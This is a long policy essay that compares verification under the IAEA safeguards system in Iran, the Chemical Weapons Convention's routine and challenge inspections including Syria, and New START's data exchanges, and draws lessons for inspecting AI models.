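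Iran offers a better test because it applied the protocol during a serious dispute. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's workshop proceedings record that it did so voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and provisionally from 2016 until 2021. In January 2020 the Agency asked for complementary access to two places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran refused for about seven months. It agreed after Rafael Grossi, the current director general, went to Tehran that August, and inspectors took their samples. The Board later based its finding of non-compliance on traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which Iran never satisfactorily explained.

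Calling a visit "complementary access" does not stop a government from refusing it when the question is serious. The modest name may make a refusal easier to reverse, because the government is then granting only what inspectors request elsewhere every few days. Iran's case in 2020 is thin support for this, since it is a single case and Iran also had a nuclear deal with European governments to protect. I give more weight to the everyday benefit that complementary access lets inspectors follow up small oddities without going to the Board.

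### Iran since June 2025

In its current dispute, Iran is refusing many of the ordinary inspections that its safeguards agreement requires, so a right to go beyond them would not help much.

Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the uranium traces. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, according to the Persian text of Grossi's report of 13 November 2026. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

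In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to many of the facilities the attacks had spared, as the IAEA (2025) told its Board that November, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. Iran stopped carrying out the arrangement after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran formally ended the arrangement after a Board resolution in November.

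A second war began on 28 February 2026 and halted all field checks again. Since then inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power reactor, most recently in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board had put this off three times, although under the Statute it "shall" report non-compliance. Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action by the Council. In November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

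Iran argues that others caused the gap in inspections by bombing sites under Agency safeguards. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Even if those complaints are fair, the safeguards agreement already provides for unusual circumstances. Paragraph 76 lets a state limit access if it works out with the Agency how inspectors can still do their job. Iran abandoned the Cairo arrangement, which served much the same purpose.

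### What a lapse does to knowledge of a stockpile

The Agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on old measurements. The stock enriched up to 60% has a one-month timeliness goal, but by mid-November 2026 nobody had verified it for 17 months. Inspectors also could not locate 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels.

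News reports still put the 60% stock at 440.9 kg, but that is an estimate for June 2025. The bombs may have destroyed some of it, and Iran may have moved some or enriched it further. The Agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If so, up to 240 kg could be somewhere else, which is nearly six significant quantities.

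Renewed access would not fully repair this. Suppose inspectors return and find 390 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%. The missing 51 kg would contain about 30 kg of uranium-235, more than the 25 kg that counts as a significant quantity, and it might be under rubble or in a hidden workshop. Even a shortfall of 42 kg, less than a tenth of the stock, is enough to leave one bomb's worth in doubt. A shortfall that large would be alarming in an undamaged plant, but after an air raid inspectors may never be able to rule out an innocent explanation.

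Satellite images cannot replace inspections. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) mentions images of vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stores uranium enriched to 60%, but such images do not show what the vehicles carry. According to Shorouk News, Grossi told the Security Council in October that monitoring from outside was no substitute for access.

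In his November report, the Director General stated that the Agency was "not able to conclude" that there had been no diversion. He was reporting that the evidence against diversion was out of date, without accusing Iran of making a bomb. Under paragraph 19, that finding is enough for the Board to act.

### Inadequate information as a trigger for AI checks

Inspectors of AI models would need a trigger like the one in paragraph 73, because proof of a violation would usually come from the test they were asking to run. They could never test a changed model if they first had to show that it gave weapons uplift.

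Inadequate information would be an easier standard to meet. A developer's change log might have a ten-day gap, or its computing records might show an unreported training run. Customers might be getting answers that the cleared version had refused to give. Any of these would leave inspectors unsure whether people were using the model they had cleared, even though none would prove that the model had become dangerous.

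One objection is that "inadequate" is so vague that inspectors might use it to go through a company's affairs at will. The IAEA's Board dealt with the breadth of paragraph 73 by keeping its use rare, which made the power harder to use when it was needed. An AI agreement could instead list the main grounds in advance, so that a request would mean only that the developer's log had a gap. If inspectors made such requests regularly, including to companies in good standing, they would not look like accusations.

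Refusal could also have a more certain consequence. The IAEA has to refer a refusal to governments, which may spend a year deciding whether to report it. An AI model's clearance could instead lapse automatically if the developer did not answer a request within a fixed number of days. This would matter only if the developer needed clearance to offer the model, so states would have to make clearance a legal requirement.

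A gap in checks on an AI model would be easier to repair than the gap in Iran. Inspectors need a finding about the model as it is now, which they could get from a new test without accounting for every change made during the gap. They still would not know what users had learned from the model in the meantime, or whether someone had copied its weights.

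## How do routine and challenge inspections work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and why is only one of them used?

By the end of August 2025, OPCW inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. They had never carried out a challenge inspection, because no member state had asked for one. Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002) records that the treaty's drafters expected routine and challenge inspections to reinforce each other.

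### How risk sets the routine schedule

The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals are ordinary industrial goods, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

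The treaty also covers "other chemical production facilities", mostly plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that are not on any of its lists. Some of these plants use equipment that can switch between products, so a few could make a nerve agent more easily than a phosgene factory could.

| Type of site | Notice | Longest routine visit | Limit on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
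| Schedule 1 | 24 to 72 hours | Agreed for each facility | No fixed number; depends on risk |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | Two per site per year |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two per site per year, plus a national limit |
| Other production facilities | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two per site per year, plus a national limit |

A state must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, but routine inspectors may visit only sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

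The national limit applies to Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities together. A state has to accept no more than three visits a year plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared in those two categories, up to a maximum of 20 visits. A country with 40 such sites can get five visits a year, so an average site might wait eight years for one. A country with 1,000 sites reaches the maximum, so an average site there might wait 50 years.

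Within that limit, a computer picks sites at random, weighting them by geography and by what the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, know about each plant. Suppose 10 plants out of 100 have worryingly flexible equipment, and each gets three times the weight of an ordinary plant. A single draw then has a 25% chance of picking one of those ten. It can still pick any of the other 90, so their operators cannot assume they will escape inspection.

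The 4,891 industry visits since 1997 average about 170 a year. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, inspectors made 241 visits. Roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection that year, so inspectors reached at most about 5% of them. Sites with more dangerous chemicals received a disproportionate share of those visits.

Declarations help the Secretariat choose where to inspect. Every year, states report their plants' past and expected activities, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out. If a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant then plans additional activities, the state must declare them at least five days before they begin. Inspectors therefore learn of changes in advance, which would also be valuable with AI models, since a developer can release a new version to millions of people in a day.

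An AI inspectorate with more models than testers could also use the weighted draw. It should be more careful about adopting the national limit, because companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and a flat cap on inspections per country would protect those two countries most.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

There is no real challenge inspection to describe, but Tucker's report includes a fictional case that 28 experts from eight countries worked through in Washington in 2002. The United States suspects the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon of making chemical weapons at an undeclared 700-acre industrial complex. The country has declared ten other sites. Eight are too small for routine inspection, and the OPCW has visited one of the remaining two. Because routine inspections cover only declared sites, the OPCW could continue them for years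 without seeing the suspect complex.

Suppose the United States submits a request for a challenge inspection to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council at 7.45 on a Monday morning. The request must name the country and the airport or border crossing that the team will use, give the type and size of the site, and describe the suspected violation and the supporting information. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, lets the requesting state withhold the exact location until shortly before the suspected state must learn it, so a leak from the Council would do less damage.

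The Council has until 7.45 that evening to stop the inspection. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority, which is 31 of the Council's 41 members. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it. In the invented case, the opponents don't have 31 votes.

After that, the deadlines run from the hour at which the team arrives in the country:

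| Hour | Latest time for each step at an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| −12 | The director-general tells the suspected state which site the team will inspect |
| 0 | The team arrives at the point of entry |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the boundary in the request or proposes a larger one |
| 36 | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| 108 | The host lets the team inside |
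| 192 | The team finishes, unless the host agrees to more time |

The wait between hours 36 and 108 gives the host and the inspectors up to 72 hours to negotiate the boundary and the terms of access. If they cannot agree on a boundary, the host's boundary is used, but it must contain the whole area in the original request. While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits, search departing lorries within limits, and take air and soil samples from a strip 50 metres wide around the outside.

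D.I.R.E. uses almost all the time it is allowed. Commercial flights are nearly full, so the team of 30 has to split up across four, and officials keep the first four inspectors at the airport until the rest arrive. The team reaches the complex after 33 hours and then waits outside until hour 108.

A cheating host could use this timetable to remove evidence. It has 24 hours between learning the location and having to record any traffic, and it keeps the record itself until the inspectors reach the boundary. Inspectors may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. Undeclared sites also get the longest delay. At a declared chemical plant, the host must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing of up to three hours, so inspectors could be inside about 27 hours after landing. The slower timetable for undeclared sites protects both military bases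 that have nothing to do with chemicals and hidden weapons plants.

Once inside, the inspectors have 84 hours, including time for sleep. D.I.R.E. has told the workers to stay at home, so almost nobody is there to interview. It lets the team see only five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random, so if one room held the evidence, the team would have a one-in-three chance of seeing it. Officials refuse to let the team sample some waste drums and offer waste water instead. The treaty lets a host shield unrelated secrets, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

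In the fictional case, the team finds no banned chemicals and leaves with several questions unanswered. D.I.R.E.'s deputy foreign minister calls the request frivolous and demands compensation for lost profits and bad publicity. The real treaty doesn't provide for that compensation, but it has the Council consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs. The inspectors' report must also say how much access the host gave them, so it would record the locked rooms.

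### Still no request by late 2026

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that nobody had requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use since the treaty took effect. An investigation of alleged use is the convention's procedure for finding out whether someone has carried out a chemical attack.

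There is no sign that any state has requested a challenge inspection since then. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's online catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*, lists 25 items dated between mid-September and 2 November 2026, and none of their titles mentions a request. The catalogue is incomplete, but the first challenge inspection in the convention's almost thirty years would be hard to miss.

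Tucker recounts that by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. Neither accuser requested a challenge inspection.

### Why governments have not asked

Tucker gives fear of retaliation as one reason that states haven't requested challenge inspections. Any state can request an inspection of any other, so an American request about a factory in Iran might lead to an Iranian request about a laboratory in Maryland. This risk would matter most to countries with secret military sites and large chemical companies, and those countries also tend to have the best intelligence about other countries' weapons. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain why no small country with little to hide has requested a challenge inspection.

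For small countries, a more likely reason for not requesting a challenge inspection is weak evidence. A request has to name a particular place, and most governments have no satellites or agents that could find one. Even the Americans in the invented case have only a doctor's account of a conversation with a factory worker, an intercepted telephone call and infrared images of activity at night, all of which could have an innocent explanation.

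A government requesting a challenge inspection may not want to reveal its best evidence, because the request goes to the Executive Council, where allies of the suspected state may have seats. Quoting a telephone call, for example, would reveal which line was tapped. The inspection mandate in the hypothetical case cites only "a report by a U.S. citizen and photographs" and omits the intercepted call. But withholding its best evidence makes it harder for the government to respond if the other side calls the request frivolous.

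States may also hold back from requesting a challenge inspection because it might find nothing. Inspectors who arrive after a clean-up may leave with no proof, and the host can present their report as an acquittal. The accuser would have lost credibility and perhaps revealed to the host which building it was watching. A government that is 70% sure of a violation might reasonably prefer to keep watching. This reason seems stronger than fear of being wrong, because it applies even when the accusation is true.

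Practical problems also make a challenge inspection more likely to fail, though they would not stop a government determined to request one. The OPCW reported in 2025 that 51 member states had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and that 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies. Inspectors normally serve for no more than seven years, so none of them can learn from a colleague who has done a real challenge inspection. In October 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that late payments by member states might force the organisation to cut back core activities, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

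The last explanation is that governments could get what they wanted without a challenge inspection. The best-known cases of the past decade have involved attacks and poisonings, not secret factories. A country where people have been poisoned can invite the OPCW to take samples there, so the inspectors don't have to enter the suspected attacker's territory. The OPCW lists operations of this broad kind in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Its laboratories confirmed the riot control agent CS in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The convention forbids the use of CS on the battlefield.

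The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a gentler procedure. Under Article IX, a member can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state, which has ten days to reply. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have experts examine the evidence. In February 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. On 5 March the five governments jointly requested clarification under Article IX. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that Russia replied eight days later and that France wrote again in May. A challenge inspection would have suited the Navalny case poorly, because the best evidence was in samples from his body and nobody had publicly identified a building to search.

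Invitations and requests for clarification work only if the state cooperates. After an earlier poisoning of Navalny, in 2020, Russia asked OPCW inspectors to visit, but the visit had still not taken place in late 2021. Fernando Arias, then the director-general, said in TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* that this was because Russia had set stricter conditions than other countries had.

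The availability of other routes, which governments are known to have used, best explains the lack of challenge inspections over the past decade. It explains less about the years before 2013, when governments were arguing about hidden production and had no good substitute. Concerns about evidence, secrecy and the risk that inspectors would find nothing probably mattered more then. Nobody has used the formal investigation of alleged use either, which suggests that governments also prefer to negotiate a procedure for each case rather than trigger a fixed one.

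### What the OPCW did in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and the threat of American air strikes. The OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared. But its staff could never confirm that the declaration was complete. By October 2024 they had recorded 26 unresolved issues, and Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

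In theory, any member could have demanded a challenge inspection in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers this option after the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people. Governments had less need of the procedure in Syria than elsewhere, because the Council's September 2013 decision already required the Secretariat to inspect other sites that a member state identified as part of the programme, unless the director-general thought it unwarranted. Under either procedure, Bashar al-Assad's government would still have controlled physical access to the sites.

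The OPCW set up the Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. Its teams interview witnesses, visit sites where they can and collect samples and munition fragments. They do not say who was responsible. The mission has continued since the war ended, and in March 2026 it was preparing a report on another 16 incidents.

For a while, a joint body of the UN and the OPCW named those responsible, but Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. In June 2018, a special session of the OPCW's conference of member states gave the job to the Secretariat, which created the Investigation and Identification Team. No country has a veto in that conference, which can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

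For example, the team's fifth report, published in January 2026, covers an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. Investigators combined witness accounts, samples and documents and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The investigation ran from March 2024 to December 2025, ending nine years after the attack, even though the government that replaced Assad's had given the team access and documents.

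Naming the attackers had some effect. In April 2021, after the team's earlier findings, the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies, SNHR explains. Syria remained a member with all its duties. It regained those rights in 2026, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* from that October.

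These missions investigate attacks, whereas a challenge inspection is supposed to find weapons before anyone uses them. The weapons Assad had kept came to light only after he fell from power in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared chemical weapons (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026), and Syria destroyed 42 munitions that August. The Secretariat believes that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, and it had visited 20 of them by March 2026.

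Evidence can also disappear under a friendly government. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the Assad era told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and Syria postponed a visit for security reasons, and the OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, where inspectors found what may have been pieces of them. Because of the delay, the OPCW could not examine the cylinders intact. The case shows that inspectors can lose evidence when a state knows long in advance where they are going, although a legal right to arrive at 12 hours' notice would not have made this trip safe.

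### Does an unused right still deter?

A defender of challenge inspections can argue that the right to request one may deter violations even if no state uses it. A government considering a secret nerve agent plant knows that any of more than 190 other states could have inspectors sent there within days, and that no ally could veto the inspection, so it may decide not to build the plant. Successful deterrence would therefore produce the present record of no requests and few secret factories.

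In January 2002 John Bolton, then an American under-secretary of state, called challenge inspections "a deterrent to would-be violators". But some officials and analysts were already worried that the right to request one would lose its credibility if no country used it soon. No country has used it in the more than two decades since, which gives a potential violator good reason to think that no request will come.

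Syria is limited evidence against the idea that the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations. Assad kept munitions at undeclared sites while any member of the convention could have requested an inspection of those sites. That threat did not persuade him to give the munitions up, though it might have persuaded him to keep fewer or to spread them out. He was also fighting a civil war with Russian support, so a government at peace might weigh the risk differently.

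The Syrian archives may better show whether the right to request a challenge inspection had any influence. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents about the old chemical weapons programme, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If officials discussed challenge inspections, moved weapons because of them or rejected a site because outsiders could reach it, the right had some influence. If they planned in detail for every other kind of visit but never mentioned challenge inspections, that would suggest they had stopped worrying about them.

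But these records come from a government that cheated, so they cannot show how many others decided not to. To find that out, historians would need papers from states that considered a weapons programme and gave it up, with dates that let them separate the effect of inspections from that of sanctions, cost or a change of leader. If intelligence agencies saw other states clearing out suspicious buildings after a first challenge inspection, that would be evidence that the risk of inspection affects behaviour and that the long disuse of challenge inspections had weakened that effect.

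Until such evidence appears, it is safer to assume the deterrent effect is real but small. An AI treaty should not rely on a right of challenge to discourage cheating unless inspectors have used that right, or something similar, often enough for developers to take it seriously.

### Who can start an inspection, and who can stop it

Arms control treaties divide these powers in very different ways.

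| Check | Who can start it | Who can legally stop it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The Agency, after consulting the state | No outside vote, but the state can withhold agreement and go to arbitration unless the Board calls its action urgent |
| Routine chemical inspection | The OPCW's Secretariat, within the yearly limits | Nobody, once it is within those limits |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member state | Three quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours |
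| Test-ban treaty inspection | Any member state, if at least 30 of the 51 council members approve | 22 council members, by withholding their votes |
| Complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention | Any member state, through the UN Security Council | Any of the Council's five permanent members |

New START was simpler, since each side could inspect the other up to a yearly quota without anyone else's permission.

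The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996 but which is not yet in force, is the most useful comparison with the chemical convention. Under both treaties, one state makes an accusation and a council votes. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless enough members object, while a test-ban inspection goes ahead only if enough members approve it within 96 hours. A government that wants to avoid offending either side will usually abstain, which helps a chemical inspection proceed but makes a test-ban inspection less likely.

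An inspection request under the test-ban treaty needs the support of 30 governments, which makes it harder to dismiss as one country's grudge. But getting those votes takes lobbying, and lobbying gives the suspect warning. Warning matters less for a nuclear explosion, which leaves seismic records and radioactive traces, than for drums of chemicals that someone can drive away overnight. A developer could restore an AI model's filters or swap in an earlier version even faster, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is the better template.

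The Convention makes challenge inspections hard to block, but none has taken place because a member state must first request one, and the OPCW's own staff cannot. In March 2026, speaking about reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the director-general said that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" and had received no sufficiently substantiated request. That November, Britain was still asking Sudan to finish investigating itself, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

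Who starts an inspection is a separate matter from who carries it out. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 99 mechanisms in the Uppsala database by who carries them out. International bodies conduct 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges. In agreements between two parties, the parties do the inspecting themselves in 58 of 61 mechanisms.

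States seem to want a neutral inspector when a visit implies an accusation, understandably, since few governments would trust a report written by their accuser. But 13 is a small number, and it reflects what treaties allow rather than what states have done. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a neutral inspectorate for challenge inspections, but no state has ever requested one.

The IAEA can start a special inspection itself but has done so only twice, so giving the inspectorate that power is not enough either. Special and challenge inspections both require somebody to conspicuously single out one state. Routine chemical inspections mostly avoid this because the treaty's limits and a weighted draw determine most of them. An AI treaty could get closer to that by having certain events, such as a gap in a developer's change log, trigger a check automatically. A right of challenge would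 still be useful for models that a developer had never declared, since there would be no log to check for gaps.

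## How did New START keep track of weapons that changed between inspections?

Most of the follow-up under New START was automatic. The United States and Russia kept a shared database current by notifying each other of changes, whether or not either suspected cheating, and inspectors checked the database against the weapons at short notice. The system ran in full for nine years and then broke down one part at a time, which makes it easier to judge what each part contributed.

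### What the two countries reported

New START set three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. A missile was deployed when it was in its launcher. Each missile counted as the number of warheads it carried, but each bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that the six-monthly updates to the database included the total number of deployed warheads and the number on missiles at each base. Each country had 30 days after each six-month period to deliver its update, so the latest totals could be seven months old just before new ones arrived.

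The United States and Russia notified each other when their weapons moved or changed. They exchanged 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year, or about five a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For example, the United States sent one every time a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours. Each country could also check the notifications against the figures the other declared every six months. If Russia declared 500 deployed missiles in March, reported 30 additions and 20 removals, and then declared 525 in September instead of 510, someone had made a mistake or left something out.

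Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner applied and never reused. This let each side track individual missiles as well as totals. If American inspectors found missile 1047 in Siberia while the database placed it in a depot near Moscow, the record was wrong. Finding two missiles with the same number would be more serious, because it could mean Russia had built one without declaring it. The treaty kept the identifiers and exact coordinates confidential but let either side publish the totals.

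### One missile, from the factory to the base

The Yars, for example, is a Russian solid-fuel intercontinental missile that travels in a sealed launch canister. The treaty starts to apply to each missile when it leaves the factory at Votkinsk. Russia must give at least 48 hours' notice of the departure, so American analysts know when to photograph the factory gate by satellite. Once the canister leaves, both sides treat it as containing a missile, so Russia cannot claim it is empty.

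The negotiators chose to have the treaty cover each launcher or bomber from a stage that outsiders could see. It covered a missile silo once builders had fitted and closed its door, a submarine's launchers when the submarine first entered the water, and a bomber when its airframe came out of the assembly building. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, although it could still use shelters and cover at missile bases.

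The Yars missile may spend no more than 30 days in transit between facilities. Until a crew installs it in a launcher, it may stay only at certain kinds of site, such as storage depots and repair plants. An inspector who found it in an ordinary warehouse would have found a violation without counting anything. Russia reports the move, and reports again when the crew loads the missile. Once loaded, the missile counts towards the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and its warheads count towards the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

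Some months later, an American team arrives for a Type One inspection, the kind that covers bases with deployed weapons. The team has given at least 32 hours' notice but names the base only after landing. At the base, Russian officers declare how many reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) are on each deployed missile. The Americans then choose one missile and count its reentry vehicles themselves. The Russians may cover the reentry vehicles so that the Americans can count them without learning their design.

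The officers have to declare a warhead count for every missile before they know which one the team will choose. The inspectors would probably miss an extra warhead on one missile out of 30, but if all 30 carried one, they would find it whichever missile they chose. The State Department counted this risk of exposure as a deterrent to false declarations.

Type Two inspections, up to eight a year, covered weapons that were not deployed. Inspectors also used them to confirm that the other side had converted or destroyed a weapon and was not misusing a site it had formerly declared. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the drop to 18 under New START was smaller than it looks, because one Type One visit did the work that had previously taken two visits and Russia had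 far fewer sites by then.

### When a modified missile became a new type

Both countries could modernise their weapons, so the treaty needed a rule for when a modified missile was no longer the missile that inspectors knew. The treaty's protocol called it a "new type" if it differed from every type already declared in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages;
- the kind of propellant in any stage;
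- its length or diameter, by more than 3%.

Engineers measured a missile's length either without the front section, which holds the warheads, or for the first stage alone. A missile body 18 metres long could grow by up to 54 centimetres, or 3%, and remain the same type. START I had been more lenient, with thresholds of 10% for length and 5% for the diameter of the first stage.

This rule is attractive because an American and a Russian who measured the same missile would get the same answer. A country with a new type had to notify the other side and exhibit the missile, so that the other side could confirm its measurements and learn how to tell it from other types. Each country also had to exhibit the first weapon of each type that it converted to another use. In the treaty's first year, the US Air Force showed Russian inspectors that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

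Russia held its best-known exhibition on 24–26 November 2019, when it showed Avangard to American inspectors, according to TASS's *Russia demonstrates Avangard hypersonic missile system to US* (2019). Avangard is a hypersonic glide vehicle, which can manoeuvre on its way to the target instead of following a predictable arc. The inspectors saw it shortly before it entered service. Russia had reportedly placed the first two in silos earlier that month and planned to make them operational in December, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Inspectors Have Examined Russia's Imminently Operational Hypersonic Missile*.

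It is less clear whether Russia was exhibiting a new type. Avangard fits on top of an SS-19 booster (Dahlgren 2019, *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States*). The treaty lists the SS-19, an old missile, as an existing type under its Russian name, RS-18. Since the definition ignores the front section, Russia could put a radically different weapon on the same booster without creating a new type.

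Russia's Defence Ministry said only that it had shown Avangard to keep the treaty "viable and effective". Article VIII uses similar words when it requires a country to clarify actions that might confuse the other side. Russia may have had that article in mind, but this is only a guess, because the phrase is common in the treaty.

Avangard's missile and warhead still counted towards the treaty's limits even though the definition left out the front section, because the treaty limited the number of weapons and not how well they could evade defences. An agreement on AI models would be about what the models can do, so a definition that left out the part that determines this would be a much bigger problem.

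### New kinds of weapon

The definition of a new type covered only the sorts of missiles and bombers that the treaty already limited. Article V dealt with other weapons by letting a country that believed a "new kind" of strategic weapon was emerging raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed problems with the treaty. The article did not define "new kind", require the owner to report one or set a deadline for deciding, so the owner could continue building the weapon during the discussions.

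New START's coverage of new kinds of weapons came into dispute after March 2018, when Vladimir Putin unveiled several, including Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile; Avangard; Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone; and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Officials in the Trump administration criticised the treaty for not covering them. Russia then said for the first time that Sarmat and Avangard would count under the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Moscow Expresses Frustration About U.S. Stance on New START*. Those two were easy to classify because both involve intercontinental ballistic missiles, but Poseidon and Burevestnik are neither ballistic missiles nor bombers. The two countries extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 without settling what to do about Poseidon and Burevestnik.

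The American critics had a point, since the weakest rule covered the least familiar weapons. The negotiators would have struggled in 2010 to write a precise rule for weapons that nobody had yet revealed. But they could have written a stronger rule by requiring each side to report anything that might qualify and giving the commission a fixed time to decide whether to count it.

### How the system came apart

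The two countries each carried out all 18 of their allowed inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By early 2023 they had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. If both had used all 18 inspections in each of the first nine years, they would have made 324, leaving only four for the period afterwards.

| Date | What stopped |
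|---|---|
| March 2020 | Both sides paused inspections because of the pandemic |
| August 2022 | Russia blocked their return, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access |
| November 2022 | Russia put off a meeting of the consultative commission, which never took place |
| 28 February 2023 | Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications |
| March 2023 | The United States stopped sending its six-monthly data |
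| 1 June 2023 | The United States stopped sending New START notifications and hosting inspections |
| 5 February 2026 | The treaty expired, and the limits with it |

The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid and its own steps lawful countermeasures. About three months after Russia stopped sharing treaty information, the United States stopped too.

Nothing comparable has replaced the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the numerical limits for a while, but the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. By October 2026, Kommersant was reporting that the two countries had no tacit understanding and were not discussing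 a new treaty. If there ever was a handshake deal, it did not last. Kommersant adds that a few Cold War agreements survive, but they reduce the risk of misunderstandings and do not limit weapons.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, so even agreeing on what limit would be fair may take years.

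### What notifications could prove without inspections

From March 2020 until February 2023, the United States and Russia kept sending each other notifications and data although no inspections were taking place. That period is the best evidence of how useful a register is without inspections.

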